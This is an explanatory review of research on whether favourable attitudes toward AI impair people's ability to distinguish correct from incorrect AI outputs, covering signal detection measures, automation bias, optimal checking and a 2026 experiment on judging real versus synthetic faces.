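# Attitudes toward AI and the ability to tell correct AI outputs from incorrect ones

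## Attitudes, trust, reliance and how judgement of AI outputs is measured

People who work with an AI system have to decide whether to use each output, and correct and incorrect outputs often look alike. Several experiments suggest that people with more positive attitudes toward AI are worse at telling them apart. Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), for instance, reported this in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*. Other experiments found no such effect, or the opposite one.

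A finding of this kind could mean that people who like AI accept more of its outputs, both correct and incorrect, or that they are worse at telling the two apart. It could also mean that liking AI makes them worse at this, so that a change of attitude would change their judgement. People can accept more outputs and still tell correct from incorrect ones just as well, and a correlation between attitude and this ability does not show that the attitude is the cause.

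### Attitude, trust and reliance

An attitude toward AI is a person's like or dislike of AI in general, not of any single system. Researchers measure it by questionnaire. Trust is the narrower expectation that a particular AI system, or AI in general, will give good outputs. Reliance is whether a person acts on an output.

A student can dislike AI and distrust its answers but still rely on them. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) studied this split between trust and reliance by having students think aloud and give interviews about answers from AI and from human experts. The students relied heavily on AI even though they distrusted it for its hallucinations (fluent but false statements), shallow reasoning and weak mathematics. They trusted human experts more but turned to them less, partly because of social barriers to asking.

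Research has not always distinguished attitudes, trust and reliance. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on people who make decisions with AI advice. They treat trust as a subjective impression and reliance as observable behaviour. Much of the work they draw on, however, defines trust as a kind of attitude, which helps to explain why the terms get confused. They point out that a person may trust a system highly just because it tends to agree with them. Such trust does not show whether the person relies on the right outputs.

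Broad dispositions also do not reliably predict behaviour. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports that earlier studies had found that people's propensity to trust, a personality trait, did not predict their reliance on AI. The paper's own experiment used measures closer to the decision itself. It examined the trust a person reported after one problem and whether that person sided with the AI on the next problem when the two disagreed. A questionnaire about AI in general is about as remote from a single decision as a personality trait is, so if its scores do correlate with people's judgement of individual outputs, that link needs explaining.

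### The General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale

Pearson and colleagues measured attitude with the General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS), a questionnaire of 20 statements that people rate on five points from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Twelve statements form a positive subscale about the usefulness and appeal of AI, such as "Artificial Intelligence is exciting" and "I would like to use Artificial Intelligence in my own job". The other eight form a negative subscale about worries and discomfort, such as "I find Artificial Intelligence sinister" and "Artificial Intelligence is used to spy on people".

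Scores on the negative subscale are easy to misread. On the positive statements, strong agreement earns 5 points and strong disagreement 1. On the negative statements the order is reversed. The score on each subscale is the average of its items, and a higher score is more favourable on both. A high score on the negative subscale therefore means few negative feelings about AI rather than enthusiasm. Someone who strongly disagrees with all eight negative statements and is neutral on all twelve positive ones scores 5 on the negative subscale and 3 on the positive one. Schepman and Rodway (2022), in *The General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS)*, describe high scorers on the negative subscale as "forgiving" toward the drawbacks of AI, which is a better word than "positive".

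Schepman and Rodway found that the two subscales correlated only loosely (about 0.40) in a sample of 304 British adults, and that a two-factor model fitted the answers much better than a one-factor model. They advise against averaging all 20 items into a single score. A study can therefore find an effect on one subscale but not the other, and describing high scorers as "people who like AI" is imprecise.

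One statement on the negative subscale comes close to trust in the sense used here, "I think artificially intelligent systems make many errors". Schepman and Rodway included it for that reason, but it had the weakest connection to the rest of the subscale. Its loading (the correlation between an item and the factor it is supposed to reflect) was about 0.31, against 0.85 for the statement that AI is sinister. Squaring a loading gives the share of variation in answers that the factor explains, which is roughly 10% for the statement about errors and 72% for the one about AI being sinister. The negative subscale therefore mostly measures unease about AI, and only weakly measures whether people expect its outputs to be right. Schepman and Rodway kept the item partly because its loading had been higher (0.47) in their first sample.

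The scale also has a ten-item version, which Schepman and Rodway (2026) tested on a representative British sample of 500 in *Validation of the Short General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale*. They kept the two subscales because public attitudes to AI are ambivalent and a single score would hide that.

### Four outcomes and two measures

A person who checks an output can accept it or reject it, and the output can be correct or incorrect. That gives four outcomes.

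| | The person accepts it | The person rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| **The output is correct** | Correct output accepted (a "hit") | Correct output rejected (a "miss"): under-reliance |
| **The output is incorrect** | Incorrect output accepted (a "false alarm"): over-reliance | Incorrect output rejected (a "correct rejection") |

The names in quotation marks come from signal detection theory, a statistical account of decisions on noisy evidence that psychologists have used since the 1960s. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposed using it to study people who oversee AI, and *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) built on that proposal. The theory is useful because it separates two parts of performance that a count of mistakes mixes together.

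Suppose each output gives the person an impression of how correct it looks. Impressions of correct outputs form a bell curve. Impressions of incorrect outputs form a second bell curve of the same width, lower on the scale, and the two overlap. The person accepts an output whenever the impression passes some threshold. Discriminability, written d', is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations. The acceptance threshold, called the criterion and written c, is measured relative to the midpoint between the peaks.

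Nobody can observe these curves directly, but two observable shares are enough to recover both numbers. Let H be the share of correct outputs that the person accepts, and F the share of incorrect outputs that the person accepts. Then:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into the point on a standard bell curve below which that share of the curve lies, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half of the curve lies below the middle, so z(50%) is 0. Similarly, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the same two formulas to language models that must decide when to act, defines z formally as the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

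The formulas follow from placing the peak for incorrect outputs at 0, the peak for correct outputs at d', and the cut-off at k. The share of each curve above the cut-off is the share of those outputs accepted, so z(F) = −k and z(H) = d' − k. Subtracting the first from the second leaves d'. Minus half their sum is k − d'/2, the distance from the midpoint between the peaks to the cut-off.

A hypothetical person who accepts 80% of the correct outputs and 40% of the incorrect ones has a z(80%) of 0.84 and a z(40%) of −0.25, so d' is about 1.09 and c is about −0.29. A d' of zero would mean the person could not tell correct outputs from incorrect ones. A negative c means the person leans toward accepting outputs, and a positive c means they lean toward rejecting them. The table compares this person (A) with three other hypothetical people.

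| Person | Correct outputs accepted | Incorrect outputs accepted | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 40% | 1.09 | −0.29 |
| B | 91% | 60% | 1.09 | −0.80 |
| C | 60% | 20% | 1.09 | 0.29 |
| D | 80% | 60% | 0.59 | −0.55 |

A, B and C discriminate equally well and differ only in how readily they accept outputs. B and D both accept 60% of the incorrect outputs, so a study that measured only over-reliance could not tell them apart. But B has a low threshold and also accepts nearly all the correct outputs, whereas D is worse at telling correct outputs from incorrect ones. If people who like AI resemble B, they accept more outputs without discriminating less well, but if they resemble D, their discrimination is poorer. Researchers cannot tell from either number whether the attitude is the cause. To find out, they have to change the attitude in an experiment or find some other way to rule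 out whatever else goes with it.

Some researchers count a caught error as the hit, as *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) does in its proposal for testing how well job candidates check AI-assisted work. Swapping the labels leaves d' unchanged but reverses the sign of c, so a negative c can mean "quick to accept" in one paper and "quick to object" in another. Short tests also complicate comparisons, because a person who catches all four errors has a rate of 100%, for which z is infinite. The usual correction adds one half to the count and one to the total, which turns four out of four into 4.5 out of 5, or 90%. With so few errors, this correction changes d' considerably, and the paper recommends estimating d' over several tasks.

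### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Concern about people who follow machines too readily began in aviation. Pearson and colleagues recount that critics were already asking nearly half a century ago whether flight-deck automation was advancing faster than anyone's understanding of what it demanded of pilots, whose job had changed from flying the aircraft to monitoring a system and stepping in when it failed. By 1998 Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues were writing about "automation bias" in high-tech cockpits. The term now covers any tendency to favour a machine's recommendation over one's own judgement or other evidence, and researchers have applied it to medicine and military work. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to discount advice because it comes from an algorithm. *Believing or doubting*, an essay from CNIL, the French data protection authority, finds experimental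 support for both tendencies and no uniform reaction to algorithms.

Aversion is fairly common. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, on tasks from skin cancer diagnosis to deepfake detection. When the AI correctly contradicted a person's own judgement, people adopted its answer only 34% of the time. They kept their own answer 80% of the time when the AI contradicted them and was wrong. The formulas above give a d' of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63 for these two averages, though Berger and colleagues estimated the values separately for each dataset. People were poor at telling correct AI answers from incorrect ones and also leaned toward rejecting the AI's advice, although the AI was right in 77% of all cases. A somewhat lower threshold for accepting its answers would often have improved their decisions, so greater acceptance should not always be treated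 as a fault.

### Judging the item and judging the output

Suppose a person has to decide whether a photograph shows a real face or a synthetic one, and an AI also gives an answer. Judging the item (whether the face is real) and judging the output (whether the AI is right about the face) are separate skills. Each has its own d', and the two values can differ widely.

If an AI is right about 90% of real faces and 90% of synthetic ones, a person who follows it every time will call 90% of real faces real and 10% of synthetic faces real. They would look excellent at telling real faces from synthetic ones, with a d' of about 2.56. Yet they would show no ability to tell the AI's correct outputs from its incorrect ones, because they accept both equally.

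A person can also appear to tell correct AI outputs from incorrect ones without considering the AI at all. Someone who never looks at the AI's answers and classifies 70% of faces correctly unaided will agree with it on 70% of the faces it gets right and 30% of those it gets wrong. This gives a d' of about 1.05 for judging the AI's output. Raees and Papangelis report a version of this objection from Schemmer and colleagues, who argued in 2023 that the older measures cannot separate real discrimination from overlap between the person's answers and the AI's.

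One remedy is to ask for the person's own answer before showing the AI's, and then look only at the cases where the two differ. Berger and colleagues define hits and false alarms on disagreements alone, and 20 of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis use some form of this two-step procedure. This is not possible when people see the item and the AI's opinion together, and a low d' on the output may then come from poor knowledge of faces as easily as from poor scrutiny of the AI. Pearson and colleagues describe their d' as sensitivity to the difference between real and synthetic faces, but they calculate it from responses to correct and incorrect guidance, so it measures how well people judge the output.

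### Why overall accuracy can mislead

The most common measure in this literature is the share of final decisions that are right, which 16 of the 22 experiments in the review report. It is simpler than the measures above, but it depends heavily on the error rate, the share of the AI's outputs that are incorrect. When the error rate is 10%, Person A in the table above is right 78% of the time, while a person who accepts every output unread is right 90% of the time. When the error rate is 50%, A is right 70% of the time and the person who accepts everything is right 50% of the time.

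Even the best threshold barely improves accuracy when errors are rare. If a wrong acceptance and a wrong rejection are equally bad, the best threshold for a given d' is c = ln(share incorrect ÷ share correct) ÷ d'. For A and an error rate of 10%, that is about −2.0. A would then accept more than 99% of correct outputs and 93% of incorrect ones, and would be right 90.2% of the time, 0.2 percentage points more than without checking. The best threshold changes when one mistake is worse than the other, such as when a missed error is a missed tumour. That is why *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* defines over-reliance as a threshold too lenient for the stakes, and reflexive suspicion as one too strict. The paper also warns that a test that counts only the errors people catch rewards suspicion, because someone who rejects everything catches every error.

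In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 items relevant to overseeing AI, such as whether an AI agent's plan was safe or whether a chatbot was lying. Some raters worked alone. Others saw three candidate answers from Anthropic's Sonnet model, each with a short rationale. Another group worked with Google's Gemini, which split each task into subtasks and filled in the answers it was confident about. For each item and condition, the researchers treated the most common answer among three raters as a committee's answer.

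Assistance changed the committees' overall accuracy little, from 62.5% without it to 61.7% with the three candidates and 64.5% with the subtasks, because gains on items the model got right nearly cancelled losses on items it got wrong. On the items the model got wrong, committee accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with Sonnet's candidates and from 36.2% to 21.8% with Gemini's subtasks. On the items the model got right, it rose by 7.3 and 11.5 points respectively. Sonnet by itself was right on 65.3% of items, so the gain on those adds about 4.8 points to overall accuracy and the loss on the rest subtracts about 5.6. Assistance made the raters' answers more like the model's, whether the model was right or wrong. Seeing the correct answer among the candidates did not help much either. On a set of items about lying chatbots, when Sonnet's favoured candidate was wrong and another was correct, only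 11% of the responses that picked a listed candidate picked the correct one.

These figures have limits as evidence on over-reliance. Shi and colleagues call them observational comparisons, since they ran the conditions as separate studies and cannot establish that raters were randomly assigned. "Wrong" describes the answer the model gave when tested by itself, which was not always the advice a rater saw. A wrong committee answer on such an item therefore does not necessarily mean that the committee accepted an incorrect output. The study also compares people who had different kinds of help, and attitude toward AI is not a variable in it.

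## How a favourable view of AI could change judgement in theory

A favourable view of AI could affect how people judge its outputs in at least three ways. It could lower their acceptance threshold, so that they accept less convincing outputs. It could lead them to sometimes copy the AI's answer without judging it at all. Or it could make them examine every output a little less closely, which leaves them with weaker evidence about whether it is correct. All three can increase over-reliance, but a lower threshold leaves d' unchanged, while copying and reduced scrutiny lower it.

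These ideas come from human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines.

### Overtrust and complacency

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes two opposite errors, misuse and disuse, and traces both partly to trust that does not match what a machine can do. Overtrust, which exceeds the machine's capabilities, leads to misuse, as when the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene after its automated navigation malfunctioned and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours. Distrust, which falls short of the machine's capabilities, leads to disuse, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

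Lee and See (2004) define trust as an attitude, specifically an expectation that a particular agent will help a person reach a goal, which is narrower than liking AI. In their account, beliefs about a machine shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on it, and the intention leads to reliance. An operator may trust a machine but still not use it, because there is no time to switch it on or because doing so takes more effort than it saves. A person's general predisposition to trust influences how much they trust a machine at first. Research on trust between people suggests that predispositions matter most in ambiguous situations and less as a relationship develops. If the same holds for AI, attitudes should matter most when people judge an unfamiliar system without feedback, and less once they have seen its record.

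Lee and See also distinguish three ways in which trust can match a machine's capabilities. Calibration is how closely the level of trust matches the level of capability. Resolution is how precisely a person's trust varies with capability, and it is poor when a large change in capability produces only a small change in trust. Specificity is how far trust is tied to particular functions and moments rather than to the whole system at all times. Someone who correctly expects an AI to be right 90% of the time has well-calibrated trust, but if they trust all its outputs equally, their trust does not help them tell correct outputs from incorrect ones.

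Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey gave attention a larger role in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments on automation bias and on complacency, which is insufficient monitoring of an automated system. Complacency appeared when people had several tasks at once and the manual ones competed with the automated one for their attention. Both experts and novices showed it, and simple practice did not remove it. Automation bias led to errors of omission, such as missing a problem because the machine raised no alarm, and errors of commission, such as following a wrong recommendation. Neither training nor instructions prevented it. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that both phenomena depend on attention and result from an interaction between the person, the situation and the machine. A person may therefore accept an incorrect output because they never looked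 at the evidence against it. An experiment that gives people only one task may also miss much of the complacency that would appear in a busy workplace.

Neither theory implies that people who trust machines must be poor at catching the machines' errors. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, who used a questionnaire to measure people's general tendency to be complacent about automation. When the machine's reliability was constant, people who scored high detected 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for those who scored low. Lee and See compare this with studies of trust between people, in which trusting people were no more gullible than others and, in one study, were better at predicting other people's trustworthiness. They suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the situation, but say this possibility deserves further study.

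### A lower threshold, copying and less scrutiny

The three routes are easiest to compare in a hypothetical example. Suppose a person sorts photographs of faces into real and synthetic, and is right 70% of the time when working alone. An AI's advice is right half the time, and the person judges the faces it gets right as accurately as the ones it gets wrong. Accepting the advice means giving the AI's answer, and rejecting it means giving the other answer. As in the earlier example with faces, someone who ignores the advice agrees with 70% of the correct advice and 30% of the incorrect advice, so d' is about 1.05 and c is 0.

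Now suppose the person studies the faces as carefully as before but sides with the AI when a face is hard to call. If c falls to −0.32, they accept about 80% of the correct advice and 42% of the incorrect advice. Over-reliance has risen by 12 percentage points, but d' is still 1.05. They are right 69% of the time, so the lower threshold has barely reduced their accuracy, even though half the advice is wrong. The result is the same if a liking for AI makes every answer look slightly more convincing. As long as correct and incorrect answers gain equally, the distance between the two bell curves does not change.

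Copying works differently. Suppose the person copies the AI's answer for one face in five and judges the other four as before. They accept all the advice that they copy, so the shares become:

correct advice accepted = 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.7) = 76%

incorrect advice accepted = 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.3) = 44%

This gives a d' of about 0.86, and the person is right 66% of the time, but d' is still 1.05 on the faces they actually judge. They can recognise synthetic faces as well as before, but they use the skill less often. A fall in d' therefore does not prove that someone has lost perceptual or reasoning ability. Greater skill would not fully protect them, because even a perfect judge who copied one answer in five would accept 20% of the incorrect advice.

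Reduced scrutiny affects the judgement of every face. If the person glances at the photographs instead of studying them, their impressions become less informative and the two bell curves overlap more. Suppose d' falls to the same 0.86 and c stays at 0. The person then accepts about 67% of the correct advice and 33% of the incorrect advice. This is more incorrect advice than before but less correct advice, whereas copying and a lower threshold each make the person accept more of both kinds.

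That difference is useful only when people have no default answer. Someone who proofreads an AI's draft usually accepts each statement unless they find a fault in it. If they read less closely, they find fewer faults, real or imagined, and accept more statements, both correct and incorrect. In the model, their threshold and d' both fall. The last row of the table shows an example.

| What the person does | Correct advice accepted | Incorrect advice accepted | d' | c | Right overall |
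|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges alone | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0 | 70% |
| Lowers the threshold | 80% | 42% | 1.05 | −0.32 | 69% |
| Copies one answer in five | 76% | 44% | 0.86 | −0.28 | 66% |
| Looks less closely | 67% | 33% | 0.86 | 0 | 67% |
| Looks less closely and lowers the threshold | 76% | 44% | 0.86 | −0.28 | 66% |

The row for copying and the last row are identical, so these people cannot be distinguished by their two acceptance rates. An experiment can separate them by including very easy items. If a person would judge a face correctly 99% of the time alone, someone who copies one answer in five will still accept about 21% of the incorrect advice. Someone who looks less closely, with d' reduced in the same proportion as before and a neutral threshold, will accept only about 3%. Measuring how long people spend on each item and where they look can also help.

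Researchers have faced the same problem in work on vigilance, where people watch for rare signals and miss more of them as time passes. In *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, McCarley and Yamani (2021) varied the difficulty of a visual task for 99 young adults and found evidence of a shift in threshold, a loss of sensitivity and lapses of attention. A commentary on their work, *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, reanalysed data from 553 people on a different task. As its title indicates, it emphasised the threshold and lapses rather than a loss of sensitivity. Copying resembles a lapse in that the person's answer does not depend on the item, so some apparent loss of sensitivity to an AI's errors could be copying.

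Copying the AI can improve a person's performance even while it lowers their discriminability. If the AI in the example were right 90% of the time, a person who copied one answer in five would be right 74% of the time, up from 70% alone, but their d' would still fall to 0.86.

### When accepting more is rational

A person who has good reason to expect few errors should accept more outputs, including some that look wrong to them. Bayes' rule shows why. It gives the odds that an output is correct once a person has seen some evidence about it:

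odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the output is correct ÷ chance of the evidence if it is incorrect)

Suppose the person in the example thinks a face is synthetic and the AI's answer is "real". Since they are right 70% of the time, they disagree with 30% of the AI's correct answers and 70% of its incorrect ones, so their disagreement multiplies the odds that the AI is correct by 3/7. If they expect the AI to be right half the time, the odds fall from 1 to 1 to 3 to 7, which is a 30% chance that the AI is correct, and they should reject its answer. If they expect it to be right 90% of the time, the odds fall from 9 to 1 to 27 to 7, which is a 79% chance, and they should accept its answer. They should accept the AI's answer over their own whenever they expect it to be right more than 70% of the time, which is how often they are right themselves.

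Real impressions vary in strength, and signal detection theory allows for this: a face with a missing ear should outweigh even a very good record. At an error rate of 10%, the best threshold is so low that this person, like Person A earlier, accepts nearly all the advice and is right 90% of the time instead of 70%. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* presents its account of the best threshold as a formal version of the calibrated trust that Lee and See described. A correct expectation used in this way changes only the threshold.

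There is evidence that people give AI too little weight by this standard. In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) model a person who adds the AI's evidence to their own in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds). Trust is the weight the person gives the AI's evidence, and a weight of 1 means they neither discount nor inflate it. The researchers fitted the model to data from 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b, and estimated a weight of about 0.29.

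In the example, the judgement of someone who is right 70% of the time is worth ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3), or 0.85, and the answer of an AI that is right 90% of the time is worth ln(0.9 ÷ 0.1), or 2.20. A person who gives the AI's answer full weight adopts it. At a weight of 0.29, the AI's answer is worth only about 0.63, so the person keeps their own. A more favourable view of AI could therefore improve the decisions of people who start with such a low weight, but the benefit depends on the system. In simulations by Kong and colleagues, correcting the weight added about 2.6 percentage points of accuracy for people who worked with GPT-4o and almost nothing for those who worked with Llama.

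Older research also found that people used automated aids inefficiently. Bartlett and McCarley, in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, cite studies in which people with an aid fell well short of the best sensitivity they could have reached. In their own experiment, aids that were 85% or 96% reliable helped people distinguish signals from noise. This measures how well people judged each item, not the aid's output, so the improvement does not mean that they could tell when the aid was wrong.

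### Where the argument for accepting more fails

The Bayesian argument depends on the expected error rate being correct. Someone who expects an error rate of 10% and sets their threshold accordingly will be right only 53% of the time if half the advice is wrong, which is much worse than they would have done alone. The argument is also about what people expect of an AI, not how much they like it, so a favourable score on the GAAIS is not by itself a reason to accept more of an AI's answers.

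An expectation of an AI's accuracy can also be right on average but too favourable for the questions the AI most often gets wrong. Suppose an AI errs on 2% of routine questions and 42% of unusual ones, and 80% of questions are routine, so its overall error rate is 10%. A person with a d' of 1.05 who knows only that average, and who applies the same low threshold for accepting every answer, will accept 94% of the AI's errors on unusual questions and correctly judge 60% of its answers to them. Adjusting the threshold to each kind of question would raise that 60% to 71%.

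The adjustment changes d' too. Each person's d' is 1.05 within each kind of question, but across all the questions pooled together, the person who adjusts has a d' of about 1.9. They judge individual answers no better than the other person does, but they have learned where the AI tends to fail, which Lee and See call functional specificity. An AI enthusiast who has used a system heavily could therefore have a higher d' than a sceptic who distrusts all its answers equally, but only if the enthusiast has learned its weak points rather than trusting everything it produces.

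The calculation with Bayes' rule treated the person's judgement and the AI's answer as independent, but both may rest on the same textbook argument or the same misleading detail in a photograph. Their agreement then adds little new information. A person who ignores this overlap counts the shared evidence twice, an error Kong and colleagues call correlation neglect. If they ignore the overlap completely and give the AI full weight, a more capable AI can make them less accurate once they already had more than half of its evidence. Some undertrust can compensate for the double counting, so the weight that gives the best results is not always 1.

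### How much checking is worth the time

The calculations so far took the person's evidence as given. In practice people choose how long to look, and expecting fewer errors is a reason to look for less time. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a search with diminishing returns. If a draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find an error that is there. The best checking time is

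V = κ × ln(q ÷ q†)

where q is the share of drafts that contain an error and q† is the share below which checking is not worthwhile. That minimum equals κ divided by the difference between the cost of missing an error and the cost of repairing it.

In Lijo's example, finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10, and dealing with a missed one takes 600, so q† is about 0.85%. According to the formulas, if 10% of drafts contain an error, the person should check for about 12 minutes and will catch 92% of the errors. If only 2% do, they should check for about 4 minutes and will catch 58%. Between eight and nine errors per thousand drafts get through in both cases, but a researcher who counted only the share of errors caught would conclude that the person had become much worse at checking. Checking less can thus be as reasonable a response to a good AI as a lower threshold.

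A person whose expectation is wrong can lose time overall. Suppose they believe that 2% of drafts contain an error when the true figure is 10%. They save about 8 minutes per draft, but more than 42 errors per thousand drafts get through, and once the time lost to those errors is included, they lose about 12 minutes per draft overall. Trusting the AI too little does less harm in this model, since overestimating the error rate by the same factor of five would lose them only about 4 minutes per draft.

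Lijo tested part of the model with AI reviewers that checked AI-written briefs against company filings. When the instructions gave a tenth of the true error rate, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. The experiment shows that understating the error rate can reduce checking and let errors through in a system with explicit costs. It is weak evidence about how attitudes affect people, since no people took part.

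People who think well of an AI may still check it carefully. *Interacting with fallible AI* (2025) argues that trust and distrust are related but separate dimensions, so someone can be high in both and will then use an AI readily but double-check its output. If so, a study that measures only trust will miss the distrust that keeps people checking. The two subscales of the GAAIS also allow for this combination. Research on "appropriate trust" rarely settles such questions through its definitions. *Interacting with fallible AI* cites a review by Mehrotra and colleagues, who found that 75% of articles on the subject did not define "appropriate trust" or related terms.

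Even where people who view AI favourably check its outputs less, their attitude may not be the cause. People who seldom notice an AI's errors have less reason to dislike it, so difficulty telling correct outputs from incorrect ones could produce a favourable attitude.

### How the error rate decides who does better

Because the best threshold depends on the error rate, changing the mix of correct and incorrect outputs in an experiment can change which of two people is more accurate. Suppose a sceptic accepts 75% of correct outputs and rejects 70% of incorrect ones, while an enthusiast accepts 88% and rejects 52%. Their d' values are almost equal, at 1.20 and 1.23, but the sceptic's c is −0.08 and the enthusiast's is −0.56, so they differ mainly in how readily they accept outputs.

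| Share of outputs that are incorrect | Sceptic right | Enthusiast right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 75% | 84% |
| About 42% | 73% | 73% |
| 4 in 7 | 72% | 67% |

An experimenter who wants plenty of errors to analyse might well make four in seven outputs incorrect, and would find that the sceptic performs better. If the AI erred one time in ten, the enthusiast would perform better, and by a wider margin. Both people would still be judging in the same way, so a comparison at one error rate may not predict who would do better with a more accurate system. The example assumes that people keep the same threshold at every error rate. If they notice that an AI is often wrong and become more cautious, the gap will narrow.

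In the middle row, the sceptic and the enthusiast are about equally accurate but make different mistakes. Out of 100 outputs, the sceptic wrongly rejects about 15 and wrongly accepts about 13, while the enthusiast wrongly rejects 7 and wrongly accepts 20. If the outputs are medical scans that the AI has marked as clear, the enthusiast's mistakes are more dangerous. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes this point about the design of AI systems, arguing that studies of accuracy and of agreement with an AI can miss a shift in the evidence people require.

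Berger and colleagues found that real tasks differ in much the same way. In one of their datasets, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone, while the AI was right 87% of the time. They would have done much better by accepting more of its advice. In another, people judging whether book reviews were positive or negative were right 88% of the time alone, compared with 84% for the AI. Their threshold was already close to neutral, and accepting more advice would not have helped them. To gain much from the AI, they needed to get better at recognising when it was right.

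## The 2026 face-judgement experiment

In the experiment by Pearson and colleagues, 295 people decided whether each of 80 faces was real or synthetic, with guidance that was wrong half the time. People with fewer worries about AI did slightly worse. The researchers found this link among participants who believed the guidance came from an AI, but no reliable link among those who believed it came from humans.

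### The task

The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory funded the researchers, who recruited participants through Prolific, an online platform for research studies. The participants' mean age was 34. Each earned £5 regardless of how many faces they judged correctly, so checking carefully earned them no extra money.

The faces came from a set of 400 real and 400 synthetic faces that Sophie Nightingale, one of the researchers, and Hany Farid had used in a 2022 study. The team picked 40 of each kind from those that people had previously classified correctly 64% to 84% of the time, which made the task difficult but possible. However, 11 of the 12 white faces were real and 14 of the 20 East Asian faces were synthetic, so anyone who noticed could have used ethnicity as a clue.

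Each face appeared with a prediction that it was real or synthetic. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of two descriptions of where the predictions came from. According to Lancaster University's press release, *Why relying on AI may lead to poor decision making*, one description was "based on the predictions of 100 humans with expertise in facial recognition" and the other was "based on an algorithm trained to classify real and synthetic faces". Neither the experts nor the algorithm existed. The researchers invented the predictions, making them right for 20 real and 20 synthetic faces and wrong for the other 40. Within each group, some participants saw correct predictions for the faces on which others saw incorrect ones, so differences between the faces could not make either correct or incorrect predictions look more persuasive.

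Participants knew that the guidance might be useful, but not how often it was right. They practised on three faces with feedback, then judged the 80 faces and rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. After the last face, they filled in the GAAIS and a questionnaire about trust in other people, and reported how much they had used the guidance.

The predictions came without reasons, so participants could tell correct guidance from incorrect only by judging the face. A chatbot's written answer, by contrast, contains claims and arguments that a reader can check.

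### How far people followed the guidance

Participants judged 67% of faces correctly with human guidance and 66% with AI guidance, which is not a reliable difference. In the table below, "followed" means a participant gave the same answer as the guidance, for whatever reason.

| Participants | Correct guidance followed (of 40) | Incorrect guidance followed (of 40) | Faces judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
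| Everyone | 30.3 | 17.3 | 66% |
| AI guidance | 30.5 | 17.9 | 66% |
| Human guidance | 30.2 | 16.7 | 67% |
| Said they always used the guidance | 29.6 | 20.1 | 62% |
| Said they sometimes used it | 30.8 | 17.1 | 67% |
| Said they did not use it | 29.6 | 14.0 | 70% |

The gap between 30.3 and 17.3 reflects how well people judged faces. It does not show that people used the guidance strategically, relying on it more when it was useful, as Pearson and colleagues conclude. A person who never read the guidance and judged 66% of faces correctly would match about 26.5 of the correct predictions and 13.5 of the incorrect ones, which is the same gap of 13. The gap was largest among people who said they had not used the guidance (15.6) and smallest among those who said they always had (9.5).

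Total agreement is a better sign of influence. Someone who ignores the guidance will agree with about 40 of the 80 predictions, whatever their skill, because half the predictions are wrong. Participants agreed with 47.6 on average, so the guidance swayed them a little. The AI group averaged 48.4 and the human group 46.9, which again is not a reliable difference. On average, participants agreed with 76% of correct guidance and 43% of incorrect guidance. These rates are close to those of the earlier hypothetical person who copies one answer in five, although other mixtures of behaviour would produce them too.

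People who said they always used the guidance agreed with an average of only 49.7 of the 80 predictions. The researchers suggest that some of them misremembered, since always using it should have led to agreement on all 80. But the option they chose was worded as always using the guidance "to help them decide", so they could have consulted it every time without always following it.

These people also followed about six more pieces of incorrect guidance than the people who said they did not use it, but no more correct guidance. If they had only been more inclined to follow the guidance, they would have followed more of both kinds. They were probably also worse at judging the faces, perhaps because people who struggle with a task look for help. Participants chose how much to use the guidance, so the fall in accuracy from 70% to 62% does not show that using it made them worse.

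It is also unclear whether the guidance changed accuracy overall, because the experiment had no group without guidance. The researchers compared their participants with a baseline of 67% from the 2022 study and found no reliable difference. However, their table of the selected faces gives an average accuracy of about 71% in the earlier study, and the main text does not explain the discrepancy. Participants scored about five points below the 71% figure. Part of such a drop would be expected even without the guidance, since faces selected for high scores in one sample tend to score lower in the next.

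### Confidence

Participants were right more often when they felt more confident, whichever kind of guidance they saw. The researchers also calculated meta-d', which measures how well a person's confidence tracks whether their judgements are right (metacognitive sensitivity). A participant's meta-d' is the d' at which someone whose confidence makes full use of the evidence behind their answers would show the same link between confidence and accuracy as the participant did. If the participant's own confidence makes full use of that evidence, their meta-d' equals their d'.

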